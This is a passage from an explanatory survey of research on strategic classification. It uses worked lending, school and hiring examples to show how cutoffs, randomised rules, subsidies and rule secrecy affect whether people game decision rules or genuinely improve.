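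The lender also has to know what it costs people to change, and a small error can greatly reduce its utility. In the three-group example, suppose moving up one step actually costs 0.35 instead of 0.3. People in the middle then prefer their 70% chance to a certain loan that leaves them with 0.65, so they stay. The lender's utility falls from 0.66 to about 0.47, slightly less than it would earn by accepting everyone. A yes-or-no policy that rejects only the bottom group would still earn 0.63. The lender could guard against costs of up to 0.4 by lowering the chance in the middle to 60%, but that policy also earns 0.63, so randomizing would no longer have any advantage.

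The policies in the credit card experiment were less fragile. Tsirtsis added random errors to the costs and the repayment estimates before running the algorithms. The iterative algorithm's utility fell as the errors grew, but it stayed above that of the cutoffs unless the errors were exceptionally large.

The fixed link between features and outcomes matters just as much. To relax this assumption, the thesis gives each person who moves a new chance of repaying that lies between their old one and the one their new features suggest:

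new chance = V × P(y = 1 | new features) + (1 − V) × P(y = 1 | old features).

The whole improvement is real if V is 1, and the response is pure gaming if V is 0. V varied at random between moves, and its typical value was shifted from near 1 to near 0 during the test. In the credit data, the iterative algorithm kept its advantage until nearly all responses were gaming.

The condition is stricter in the three-group example. If V is the same for everyone, the policy with a 70% chance earns 0.435 + 0.225V, while the best yes-or-no policy earns 0.48 + 0.15V. The random policy is better only if more than 60% of the apparent improvement is real. If every response is gaming, the random policy earns less than accepting everyone.

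### Is it fair to decide by lottery?

Under the 70% policy, half of all applicants end up in the middle group with identical features, and three in ten of that group get no loan. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) notes that random decisions conflict with an intuitive idea of fairness, because the same person may get different answers on different occasions. The objection also applies to random rules designed to prevent gaming, which *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) compares with deterministic ones.

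Wu and colleagues also point out that random decisions are vulnerable to repeated attempts. If rejected applicants could try once more at no cost, the chance of getting a loan from the middle group would rise from 70% to 91%. Nobody in that group would then move to the top at a cost of 0.3, and the lender's utility would fall to about 0.58. A lender using this policy has to make each decision final, at least for a while, which makes an unlucky draw more serious for the applicant.

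One reply is that fairness should concern people's chances, not the results of the draw. Wu and colleagues use a definition under which similar people must have similar chances:

|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ α × d(x, x′) + β,

where d measures how different two people are, and α and β are constants that set how much their chances may differ. (This α has nothing to do with the cost of changing features.) A strict cutoff violates this when β is small, since two applicants on either side of it can be almost identical and have chances of 0 and 1. Random policies can change more gradually. Under the step-like policies for additive costs, the difference in chances between two profitable feature values is never larger than the cost of moving up from one to the other. But that cost measures how hard it is to change, which may have little to do with how likely people are to repay. The reply also does nothing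 for an applicant who accepts that the odds were equal but wants a reason for the rejection.

A lender can avoid treating identical applicants differently by drawing a single random number for everyone. Wu and colleagues study this method for turning random classifiers into deterministic ones. The lender draws a number between 0 and 1 and accepts everybody whose chance of acceptance under the policy is at least that high. In the three-group example, it accepts both the top and middle groups 70% of the time, earning 0.75, and only the top group 30% of the time, earning 0.45. Everyone keeps the same chance of acceptance and the lender still earns 0.66 on average, but its earnings vary much more.

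The lender can publish the chances in advance, but it must draw the number after people have changed their features. If applicants knew the number before they responded, they would face an ordinary yes-or-no policy, and the lender would earn 0.63 after a low draw and 0.45 after a high one, an average of about 0.58. If the lender makes a new draw every month, identical people who apply in different months may still get different answers.

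The lender may not need randomness if people can make changes of any size. In *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, Augias and Perez-Richet (2023) study a decision maker that selects people by a single continuous characteristic, which people can genuinely improve. The cost of improvement rises with the square of its size, and the value of accepting someone rises in proportion to the characteristic. Augias and Perez-Richet prove that a pass mark is optimal if people become steadily rarer above the lowest level worth accepting. A random rule would encourage people above the pass mark to improve further. But it would reject some who had made the effort, and discourage people lower down who would have worked to reach a pass mark. When fewer people are at the top, these losses outweigh the gain. A pass mark is still optimal if the decision maker has a limited number of places, or if it wants to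 maximise total welfare.

This is consistent with the three-group example, even though costs there also rise with the square of the distance and the higher groups are smaller, because people in the example can move only in whole steps. If they could stop anywhere in between, and repayment rose evenly along the way, people at the bottom would be willing to move up about 1.8 steps. A cutoff there would bring everyone to at least a 94% chance of repaying and earn the lender about 0.85, compared with 0.66 from the random policy. A lender that uses a detailed credit score is closer to this situation than one that sorts applicants into three broad groups.

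## Which rules produce the most improvement?

A lender that maximises profit encourages improvement only as far as this raises its profit. A public university or a health agency may instead want to raise the quality of a whole population, or to get as many people as possible up to a standard without accepting anyone who falls short of it. These aims call for different rules, and some aims are much easier to achieve than others.

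### Raising average quality

*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) studies a decision maker who wants to raise the average quality of everyone, accepted or not. Quality is a known weighted sum of features, but the decision maker can't observe all of them. The effort a change takes is proportional to the straight-line distance between a person's old and new features, so working on several features together takes less effort than working on them one at a time. For example, a student who reads novels improves their vocabulary, writing and critical analysis at once.

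Suppose first that the score itself is the reward, as when an insurer's discount grows with a driver's safety score. The best linear score then weights the visible features in the same proportions as in true quality and leaves out the hidden ones. This is called a projection because it is the closest direction to true quality that the decision maker can observe.

For example, suppose quality is 0.48 × mathematics + 0.64 × writing + 0.60 × persistence, and a college observes only mathematics and writing. Students move in the direction that raises their score fastest, which is the direction of the published weights.

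| Published weights (mathematics : writing) | Quality gained per unit of distance |
|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 0.48 |
| 0 : 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 : 4, as in true quality | 0.80 |

The college can find these weights without data about its applicants, because the best direction is the same wherever they start. Persistence stays the same under all four rules. In this model, work on visible features never affects hidden ones, unlike in Shavit and colleagues' insurance example, where buying a car made people drive more carefully.

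The theorem gives the best direction but not a realistic amount of improvement. The reward and the cost both grow in proportion to distance, so people either do nothing or improve without limit.

### Why cutoffs are harder

A cutoff affects only the people within reach of it, so the decision maker has to find both a direction that matches true quality and a cutoff that many people are willing to work towards. The projection can be a poor choice.

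In one of Haghtalab and colleagues' examples, mathematics, writing and persistence count equally toward quality. Suppose all applicants have the same writing mark, their mathematics marks are spread evenly over 20 points, and each will move up to one point to be accepted. A cutoff one point above the common writing mark gets everyone to improve by one point. The projection gives the two marks equal weight, but a cutoff on their sum gets only about 7% of applicants to improve, by half a point on average. That cutoff raises average quality by a twentieth as much as the writing cutoff.

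In general, it is hard to find a line with many people just below it, even approximately. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the decision maker has a tool for finding such dense regions, and note that existing software usually does this well in practice. They also assume that the features contain random measurement error, so a slight change in the rule can't have a large effect. Under these assumptions, a fast algorithm achieves at least about a quarter of the largest possible gain.

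The quarter arises because the tool counts people without considering how far they will move. Suppose it finds a cutoff that 100 people can reach by moving up to one point each, so they can move at most 100 points in total. If at least half of them are half a point or more away, they move at least 25 points in total. Otherwise, at least 50 people are closer than that, and the decision maker raises the cutoff by half a point so that each of them moves at least half a point, which again totals at least 25. The actual result will often be better, but the guarantee requires the decision maker to know true quality and improving to be equally hard for everyone.

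### Accepting only qualified people

A rule that raises average quality may still accept unqualified people. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) looks for rules that accept no unqualified people and as many qualified people as possible, including those who become qualified in response to the rule.

In their school example, the school chooses graduation criteria from a list, and a student has to meet only one of them. Each student picks the easiest criterion, which may or may not make them truly qualified. Suppose there are three students and three possible criteria, with these costs:

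| Student | Exam | Portfolio | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.2, by gaming | 0.5, by gaming | 0.8, by improving |
| Ben | 0.3, by improving | 0.6, by improving | Out of reach |
| Carla | 0.4, by improving | 0.7, by improving | 0.9, by improving |

The algorithm starts with the full list and deletes any criterion that somebody games. The school drops the exam because Anna games it, then drops the portfolio because she games that next. Only the project is left, and Anna and Carla complete it honestly.

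No deletion is a mistake, because the exam is Anna's easiest option and she would game it under any selection that included it. Once the exam is gone, the same is true of the portfolio. The remaining criteria form the largest selection that nobody games, and anyone who could become qualified under a smaller acceptable selection also becomes qualified under this one. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of students times the number of criteria.

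However, the ban on unqualified graduates can hurt students. Ben could have passed the exam honestly, but now he can't graduate, and Carla's cost has risen from 0.4 to 0.9. The school would have to drop the exam because of Anna even if there were fifty students like Ben.

Allowing a few mistakes would help students like Ben, but it makes the problem NP-hard. Suppose each criterion attracts one student who games it and several who meet it honestly. A school that tolerates k unqualified graduates then has to find the k criteria that together attract the most honest students, which is a known NP-hard problem. Even if the school tolerates no mistakes, the problem is NP-hard when it can set any combination of features as a target instead of choosing from a list.

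The problem is easier for linear rules. Ahmadi and colleagues give a fast method for deciding whether some linear rule accepts everyone who is already qualified, gets everyone who can become qualified to do so, and rejects the rest. When each unit of a feature takes a fixed amount of effort to change, people again put all their effort into the feature that raises their score most per unit of effort. If this is an improvement feature under the true standard, no rule does better than publishing that standard. If it is a gaming feature, the raised cutoff still accepts exactly the people who were qualified at the start, but nobody improves.

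Changing the weights may then help. Suppose skill and presentation count equally towards the true standard, but gaining a unit of skill takes 0.5 units of effort and gaining a unit of presentation takes 0.25. People will work on presentation unless the rule gives skill at least twice the weight of presentation. But such a rule no longer matches the true standard, so it may accept some unqualified people with high skill and poor presentation.

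A school also has to find out how its students will respond. With ten criteria, if the school knows every option each student has, a sample of about 200 students is enough to be 95% sure that at most 5% of people graduate unqualified and that the share who graduate qualified is within five percentage points of the best possible. If the school sees only which criterion each student chose and whether they turned out to be qualified, about 1,060 students are enough.

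### When an extra target reduces improvement

*Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022), by the same four researchers, studies a school that can set several targets and wants the largest total improvement. Students get credit for completing a project above their current skill level. Each student picks the nearest project they can reach, and completing it raises their skill to the project's level.

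Suppose one student starts at level 0 and another at level 4, and each can improve by up to 10 levels.

| Project levels | First student improves by | Second student improves by | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 and 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 and 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 14 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Adding a beginner's project at level 5 cuts the total improvement from 16 to 6, because both students now stop there, even though the beginner could reach level 10. An extra project helps if it is within reach of a student who would otherwise give up. For example, if the second student started at level 12, projects at levels 10 and 22 would get both students to improve by 10, while either project alone would help only one.

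The best targets are easy to compute even with many students, because the school needs to consider only the levels where students start and the highest level each student can reach. It could raise any other target slightly without changing who aims for it, and those students would improve more. The time needed to find the best combination grows with the cube of the number of students.

The loss from extra targets depends on students stopping after one project. If they continued to another project, the one at level 5 could be a step towards level 10, as in the promotion ladders of Huang and colleagues. The model fits a single diploma or certificate better than a course in which students keep earning credit.

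### What happens to accuracy?

Real improvement can also make decisions more accurate. For a single score, and assuming a fixed link between features and outcomes, Shrivastava and colleagues find that the most accurate cutoff lies between the ordinary cutoff and the higher one designed to counter gaming.

In the lending example, these two cutoffs are 600 and 620. The lender cares about profit instead of the number of errors, but it faces a similar choice. The table shows what the lender earns from the hundred applicants who start between 580 and 599 if each extra point raises the chance of repayment by half a percentage point.

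| Cutoff | Applicants who reach it | Share who repay | Lender's gain, in repaid loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 80% | 0 |
| 605 | 75 | 82.5% | 1.9 |
| 610 | 50 | 85% | 2.5 |
| 615 | 25 | 87.5% | 1.9 |
| 620 | 0 | – | 0 |

For this group, the best balance between larger improvements and fewer people trying is exactly halfway, at 610.

The best cutoff is higher when some applicants start at 600 or above, because a higher cutoff gives them a reason to improve too. If there were also five applicants at each score from 600 to 619, the lender would earn the most with a cutoff of 620.

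The best cutoff can be higher than that, although Shrivastava and colleagues state their upper limit for any population in which better scores mean better outcomes. Suppose nearly all applicants start between 610 and 619. They can all reach 630, where 95% repay, so the lender earns more with that cutoff than with 620, where 90% repay. The higher cutoff also produces fewer errors, because nearly everyone still gets a loan and more of them repay. The lower limit is more reliable, because with a cutoff below 600, the lender loses money on everyone who moves up just far enough to reach it.

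Shrivastava and colleagues also compare the two simpler rules, for a decision maker that can't estimate how outcomes will change. They prove that the best rule against gaming makes no more errors than the ordinary one, even if people respond by really improving. The lending example shows why. When the cutoff rises from 600 to 620, the lender loses only applicants on whom it would have broken even, and those who start between 600 and 619 become better borrowers. But applicants who start below 600 no longer improve.

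Their experiments compared trained classifiers on four real datasets and an artificial one, with simulated responses. These are the results for data on Americans' incomes:

| Classifier | People who responded | People whose outcome went from bad to good | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
| Built against gaming | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
| Built for improvement | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |

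The classifier built for improvement had the lowest error on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, the classifier built against gaming had a slightly lower error (15.5% versus 15.8%). But on the law school data, its error was 30%, compared with 5% for the ordinary classifier. The theorem is about the best possible rule of each kind, and a trained classifier can do much worse.

### When learning gets easier or harder

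So far, the lender has known how scores relate to repayment. Usually it has to learn this from a limited number of records, and under ordinary learning theory, some error remains however many records it has. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) found in *PAC Learning with Improvements* that people's ability to improve can eliminate this error.

Suppose that everyone with a score of at least 600 repays and nobody else does, but the lender doesn't know that threshold. If people can genuinely raise their scores by up to 20 points, any cutoff from 600 to 620 gives perfect results, because everyone who reaches it will repay and everyone who was qualified at the start can reach it. The lender can set the cutoff at the lowest score among past borrowers who repaid. If scores are spread evenly over 1,000 points, about 150 records give a 95% chance that this score is no higher than 620.

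In general, a rule should be cautious about whom it accepts. A qualified person it rejects may still be able to change their features to ones it accepts. But if the rule accepts features that don't lead to repayment, other people may adopt them. In experiments on three real datasets and an artificial one, Attias and colleagues trained classifiers with a larger penalty for wrongful acceptances than for wrongful rejections. These classifiers often made more errors than standard ones at first, but their errors fell quickly as the simulated applicants improved, sometimes to zero.

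A rule can have zero error and still fail to improve everyone who could improve. With a published cutoff of 615, people who start between 580 and 594 could have reached the true standard of 600, but they can't reach the cutoff. The lender correctly rejects them, so they don't count as errors. Attias and colleagues define a second measure, which counts people who could have become qualified but had no way to do so under the rule. They show that enough data can bring both measures to zero in a model where people move between neighbouring points on a network.

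Improvement can also make learning harder. In another of their examples, scores run from 0 to 1, and people are qualified if they score between 0.25 and 0.75, except at one score that the lender can't identify from its records. People outside this range can move anywhere, while those inside it can't move at all. If the lender accepts most of the range, it will probably include the bad score, and everyone outside may move there. If it accepts only a small part, it turns away many qualified people who can't move. The expected error is at least 25% however much data the lender has, although the same pattern is easy to learn when nobody moves. This result assumes that people who move choose the accepted score that is worst for the lender. If they spread out over the range, the bad score would hardly matter.

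Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, identified exactly which families of rules avoid this problem. They assume that a decision maker chooses from a family containing a correct rule, and they require learning to succeed for every population and every possible pattern of improvement. The family must have a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that Sundaram and colleagues adapted to gaming. It must also contain a most cautious rule for any set of records that includes at least one unqualified person, meaning a rule that fits all the records and accepts only features that every other fitting rule also accepts.

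Cutoffs on a single score meet this condition, because the highest cutoff that fits the records is the most cautious. Rules that accept two separate ranges of scores don't. Suppose people with scores of 1, 2 and 3 were qualified and someone with a score of 10 was not. One rule could accept 1 and everything from 2 to 3, and another could accept everything from 1 to 2 and also 3. Each accepts scores that the other rejects, and no two-range rule that fits the records is more cautious than both. The family doesn't need a most cautious rule if all the records are of qualified people, because nearly everyone is then likely to be qualified and any rule that fits is good enough.

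Errors in the records make caution harder, because a weak student may have passed by luck. Sharma and Sun show that if such errors are limited and the population has a suitable shape, a decision maker using linear rules can still match the lowest possible error, whereas in ordinary learning it could only get close.

### When people choose between gaming and improving

These accuracy results assume that when people change their features in response to a rule, their outcomes change according to the true relationship between the two. If people can also game the rule, the decision maker has to make improving a better option for them than gaming.

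Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume that each action has a fixed cost and raises the score by a random amount. Improvement costs more, but it tends to raise the score further and always makes the person qualified. Someone therefore improves if

extra chance of acceptance from improving instead of gaming > extra cost of improving,

as long as improving is also better than doing nothing.

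Suppose gaming costs 0.2 and adds 0 to 20 points, while improvement costs 0.5 and adds 10 to 40, with every amount in each range equally likely. People less than 6 points below the cutoff will game, because that will probably be enough. Those between 6 and 25 points below will improve, and those further below will do nothing.

With a cutoff of 600, the people who game start between 595 and 599, slightly below the lender's standard. If the lender raises the cutoff to 610, people in that range improve instead, and the people who game are those who start between 605 and 609. This second group were already good borrowers, so their gaming does the lender little harm. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find more generally that a firm that anticipates responses sets a stricter cutoff, which leads unqualified people to improve while some qualified people game. But some people can no longer reach the stricter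 cutoff. In the example, those who start between 575 and 584 would have improved to reach 600, but they do nothing when the cutoff is 610.

A stricter cutoff can have the opposite effect if people don't know how far they are from it. In Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, unqualified students decide how to prepare for an exam before they know what they would score. They can hire an impostor, whose marks will look like a qualified student's, but the college detects this with probability ε and rejects them. Or they can study, which makes them qualified with probability q and otherwise improves their marks only a little. A student cheats if

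(1 − q) × (A − B) − ε × A ≥ cost of cheating − cost of studying,

where A is a qualified student's chance of passing and B is the chance for someone who studied without becoming qualified.

If A is 0.8, B is 0.4 and q is 0.5, a detection rate of 10% makes the left side 0.12, so students cheat unless cheating costs at least 0.12 more than studying. A detection rate of 30% lowers the left side to −0.04, so they cheat only if cheating costs at least 0.04 less than studying.

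Xie and colleagues prove that if q + ε is at least 1, cheating becomes more common as the cutoff rises. In this case, studying gives students a better chance of acceptance than cheating, but the advantage disappears as the exam becomes nearly impossible to pass, so more students choose whichever is easier for them. If q + ε is below 1, cheating becomes more common as the cutoff rises, then less common. Whether a stricter rule encourages improvement therefore depends partly on what people know. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model is a closer match for loan applicants who can look up their credit scores, and Xie and colleagues' model is a closer match for students facing a new exam.

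Xie and colleagues also split the effect of responses on the decision maker's utility into a gain from successful improvement, a loss from failed improvement and a loss from gaming. A decision maker can weight these parts differently when choosing its cutoff. If q + ε is at least 1, for example, the gain from successful improvement is larger at lower cutoffs, where more people study and more of them pass. Giving that gain extra weight therefore lowers the cutoff and reduces cheating. It also lowers the decision maker's own utility, which the cutoff chosen under the original weights had maximized.

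No cutoff can make improvement worthwhile if gaming raises the same score at a lower cost per point, as on a single test in Huang and colleagues' models. *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the costs instead, for example by subsidising tutoring. People choose improvement over gaming if the subsidy makes improvement cost no more per point, assuming that those who are indifferent choose to improve.

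Suppose raising a score by one point costs an applicant 0.05 through improvement and 0.03 through gaming, where 1 is the value of a loan to the applicant. Without a subsidy, an applicant at 590 reaches a cutoff of 600 by gaming, at a cost of 0.30. A subsidy of 0.02 per point lowers the cost of improving to 0.30 as well, so the applicant improves. The lender pays 0.20, and the chance of repayment rises from 75% to 80%. The subsidy is therefore profitable only if a loan is worth less than a quarter as much to the applicant as a repaid loan is to the lender. With a smaller subsidy, the applicant would still game.

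If the lender won't pay, a government could run the scheme and charge the lender for the benefit it receives. Jin and colleagues study this arrangement on the condition that the government covers its costs and neither the lender nor the applicants are worse off for taking part. They also prove that a decision maker never gains by subsidising gaming, and subsidies can harm the people they are meant to help. Whoever pays for the subsidy therefore has to be able to tell real improvement from gaming. Subsidised tutoring, for instance, has to teach the subject and not just ways to pass the test.

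## Is it better to publish the rule or keep it secret?

The rules described so far depend on people knowing them, but many decision makers keep theirs secret. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. Fair Isaac, an American credit-scoring company, withholds its exact formula to make gaming harder, and Google keeps changing its secret search ranking for the same reason.

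The case for secrecy is that people can't game a rule they can't see. In the lending example, if every response is gaming, a lender that publishes its cutoff has to set it at 620 instead of 600, and good borrowers with scores in between have to game their way up to 620 to be approved. If secrecy stopped people from responding at all, the lender could leave the cutoff at 600 and approve the same people without any of them having to game their scores.

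Police make a similar argument about people who want to avoid detection. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects examples from the United States. The FBI objected to discussing its phone-tracking devices in court because suspects could use the details to develop countermeasures. New York's police department resisted handing over data on its street stops because the data would reveal its methods.

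But secrecy rarely stops people from responding, because rules leak or outsiders work them out, as Hardt and colleagues warned. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA campaign collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit score. Applicants with inside information, or with friends who recently got loans, can game a secret rule better than everyone else. Secrecy also makes it harder for people who want to improve, because they don't know what the lender is looking for.

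### When does disclosure lead to gaming?

Cofone and Strandburg, who are legal scholars, argue that officials and companies overstate the danger. People can rarely alter the data that a rule uses, so they have to change the behaviour that the data records. Whether disclosure leads to harmful gaming then depends on three things:

- how closely the recorded features follow what the decision maker really wants to know
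- how easily people can change those features
- whether the changes lead to wrong decisions

The stated purpose of a loan is a bad feature for a lender to disclose because borrowers can easily change what they state, the change doesn't make them more likely to repay, and it is unlikely to correct a mistake by the lender. Disclosing that length of credit history matters does little harm because borrowers can't speed it up. Disclosing that debt matters may even help if paying it off makes borrowers more likely to repay. Disclosure can also correct a mistake if a reliable borrower with an unusual record adjusts it to get a loan they deserve.

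Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complicated rules are hard to game, because people can't easily tell which change would help them. But a published rule that nobody can understand also gives honest applicants nothing to work towards.

A decision maker can also often reveal important parts of its rule without making the rule easy to game. It could also look for features that are harder to fake. Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision makers may prefer secrecy out of self-interest, even when disclosure would be better for society. Their article is a legal analysis, so it shows where to look for gaming but doesn't measure how common it is.

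### How small misjudgements cause large errors

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a decision maker that prepares for gaming, like the lender with a cutoff of 620, but also keeps its rule secret. They define the *price of opacity* as

price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess of the rule − error when they respond to the rule itself.

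If the price is positive, publishing the rule leads to more accurate decisions.

Suppose 200 applicants start with scores from 580 to 619, five at each score. The 100 who start at 600 or above will repay and the other 100 won't, whatever they do to their scores. As before, each applicant will raise their score by as much as 20 points to reach what they believe is the cutoff. The table shows how many of the 200 the lender misjudges.

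| What applicants believe | Errors with a cutoff of 600 | Errors with a cutoff of 620 |
|---|---|---|
| The true cutoff | 100 | 0 |
| A cutoff two points too low | 0 | 100 |
| A cutoff two points too high | 90 | 10 |
| Nothing, so they don't respond | 0 | 100 |

If the cutoff is 620 and applicants believe it is 618, those who start between 600 and 617 raise their scores to 618. Those at 618 and 619 think they already qualify, so the lender rejects all hundred good borrowers. Only ten of them started with scores between the believed cutoff and the real one, but the other ninety moved there. If applicants believe the cutoff is 622, most raise their scores to 622 and get their loans. Only the ten at 600 and 601 give up, because they can't reach 622.

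For a cutoff of 620, the price of opacity is 50 percentage points if the applicants' guesses are slightly low and 5 if they are slightly high. For a cutoff of 600, it is −50 if the guesses are slightly low and −5 if they are slightly high. These wrong guesses help a lender that hasn't prepared for gaming, because they keep out some or all of the applicants who would have gamed the rule. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price of opacity in a simulation with two overlapping groups of applicants, and it stayed negative as the applicants' guesses improved.

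In their model, every decision that changes because of a wrong guess is a rejection of someone the published rule would have accepted. Some of these rejections correct errors, but they can't correct more errors than the published rule makes. Secrecy is therefore certain to increase the total error if

share of people whose decision changes > 2 × error rate of the published rule.

Suppose the published rule misjudges 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the decision for 12%. Secrecy can correct the decision for at most 5% of applicants, so it introduces new errors for at least 7%. Secrecy can also do harm when it changes fewer decisions, but whether it does depends on which applicants are affected.

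Secrecy can add many errors even when applicants have good information about the rule. In a simulation with scores on a bell curve, it added about 30 percentage points of error when each applicant had seen a hundred decisions and could estimate the cutoff almost exactly. Roughly half of such estimates are slightly too low, and the lender rejects applicants who narrowly miss the cutoff as a result.

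Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. They used the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues to choose a rule based on six features, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. Simulated applicants then estimated the rule from samples of past decisions. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points of error when the samples were small, and still added about 4 when each applicant had 4,096 decisions. Applicants counted as qualified if Prosper had given them a good credit grade, so the experiment doesn't show how secrecy would affect actual repayment.

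In another version, applicants learned about the rule only from their friends and friends of friends on the site. One borrower would have got a loan without changing any features, but the lender had rejected all but one of their contacts. This gave the borrower a wrong idea of the rule, so they changed their features and were denied the loan.

Hiding the rule also makes it harder for the lender to predict how people will respond. If the lender knew that applicants would always guess the cutoff two points too low, it could sort them perfectly with a secret cutoff of 600, and no good borrower would have to raise their score. Ghalme and colleagues show that a decision maker who knows how people's guesses depend on the rule can learn a good rule from data, much as it could with a published one. But if the lender counts on low guesses and the applicants guess correctly, it accepts all hundred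 bad borrowers.

### When the rule keeps changing

People may know a decision maker's past rules but not its current one. Universities, for example, often publish the previous year's cutoffs. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang assume that people respond to a weighted average of past rules:

(last rule + g × the one before + g² × the one before that + …) ÷ (1 + g + g² + …).

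Each rule counts as 1 for features it accepts and 0 for features it rejects, and people choose the features with the highest average. The memory factor g is between 0 and 1. When g is close to 0, people look only at the most recent rule, and when it is close to 1, they weight all past rules about equally.

Suppose a lender has long accepted document A but discovers that it should accept document B instead. Good borrowers can present one or the other. If the lender publishes the change, good borrowers switch to B immediately. If it doesn't, they keep presenting A until the rules that accept B have more than half the weight. By the formula, this takes seven rounds if g is 0.9 and 69 if g is 0.99. The lender wrongly rejects good borrowers in all of those rounds, even though its new rule is correct.

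Secrecy also makes it harder for the lender to learn from its mistakes. Under a published rule, people who can't qualify normally leave their features alone, so the lender can see what kind of person it has wrongly rejected. Under a secret rule, they may change their features and still be rejected. If people from ten different starting points all end up with the same features, the lender can't tell which of them it should have accepted. The same problem arises under a published rule if rejected people change their features anyway.

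Shao and colleagues calculate how many mistakes a decision maker might make in the worst case while it learns the right rule. Their bounds depend on three numbers besides g:

- d, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes a learner can't avoid even if nobody responds.
- k_out is the largest number of different feature sets that one person can choose from.
- k_in is the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same features.

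With a published rule, the worst case is proportional to d × k_out. With a secret rule, it is at most about d × k_out × k_in ÷ (1 − g), apart from a logarithmic factor. Shao and colleagues prove that the factor k_in is unavoidable in some cases and the factor 1 ÷ (1 − g) in others. They leave open whether both factors can apply in full at once. If there are only a few candidate rules, a cautious method can keep the number of mistakes roughly proportional to the number of candidates.

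A decision maker that keeps its rule secret should therefore change it rarely. One algorithm waits for several mistakes before each revision, so that people have time to update their beliefs. If g is 0.9, it waits for 12 mistakes. But if people sometimes experiment with features that look second best, the decision maker can still go on making mistakes forever, even with the right rule.

These results apply when the decision maker doesn't randomise and some rule would classify everyone correctly. The bounds are also worst-case, so a secret rule may do much better with typical applicants.

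### Giving up a useful clue

In the models above, people's responses never change their true quality. Wang and colleagues study a firm that may gain from publishing its rule because applicants respond by getting more education. The firm pays a fixed wage and wants to hire able workers. It considers education, which makes people more productive, and a second feature that is only correlated with ability, such as wearing glasses. The second feature takes almost no effort to change. Applicants know that education counts, but they don't know what the second feature is unless the firm publishes its rule.

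Suppose the wage is 1 and half of the applicants are able. An able worker produces 1.6, other workers produce nothing, and education adds 0.5 to any worker's output. Of the able applicants, 80% wear glasses, compared with 20% of the others. If the rule is secret, the firm can hire people with glasses. Able applicants have little reason to study, because most of them will get the job anyway. If the firm publishes the rule, everyone gets glasses, so able applicants need education to stand out.

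Wang and colleagues' formulas give the following results for different costs of education. Gains are averages per applicant, listed first for a secret rule and then for a published one.

| Cost of education (able, others) | Who studies under a secret rule | Who studies under a published rule | Firm's gain | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10, 1.20 | Nobody | Nobody | 0.14 → 0 | 0.50 → 0 |
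| 0.40, 1.10 | Nobody | Able applicants | 0.14 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.30 |
| 0.40, 0.90 | Nobody | Everyone | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.35 |
| 0.10, 1.10 | Able applicants | Able applicants | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| 0.06, 0.10 | Everyone | Everyone | 0.39 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.92 |

In these examples, the firm gains from publishing only if more people study as a result. When education costs one group 0.40 and the other 1.10, it separates them perfectly. When it costs them 0.40 and 0.90, everyone studies and the firm can't tell the groups apart, but it still gains because everyone is more productive. If education added only 0.3 to productivity, though, the firm would gain less by publishing the rule (0.10) than by keeping it secret (0.14). If education costs too much for anyone to study, publishing only makes the glasses useless as a clue.

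A better clue can strengthen the case for revealing it. Suppose 95% of able applicants wear glasses and 5% of the others do. If the firm keeps its rule secret, able applicants won't study even if education costs them just 0.10, because they are almost certain to get the job without it. The firm gets them to study by publishing the rule.

The gain from publishing at costs of 0.40 and 1.10 also depends on what happens when the rule is secret. If the firm hired only educated people and only able applicants studied, nobody would have a reason to change, and the firm would earn 0.55 without publishing its rule. Wang and colleagues assume that applicants settle on the outcome that is best for both groups, which here means that nobody studies. They deliberately give the firm no advantage from commitment, so commitment doesn't explain the gain from publishing.

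### Publishing the odds but not the draw

A decision maker can publish its whole rule and still leave people unsure of the decision. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of the applicants have a true score of 1 and half have a 2. Only those with a true score of 2 are qualified, but anyone with a 1 can fake a 2 at a cost of 0.5. There is no higher score, so the decision maker can't raise the cutoff. Any yes-or-no rule therefore treats everyone alike and is right only half the time.

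If the decision maker instead accepts everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1, faking costs 0.5 and raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.5, so nobody fakes and 75% of the decisions are right. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* proves, for a more general model, that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best yes-or-no rule. The extra error from limited training data shrinks equally fast for both kinds of rule as the amount of data grows.

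Braverman and Garg also judge rules by their accuracy minus the amount qualified people spend on changing their features. They prove that, for a broad family of cost functions, some random rule achieves the best possible result on this measure without giving anyone a reason to change their features. But once nobody fakes, the decision maker can see exactly who is qualified and is tempted to reject everyone with a 1. Any random rule that beats the best yes-or-no rule creates a similar temptation, so it works only if the decision maker can commit to it.

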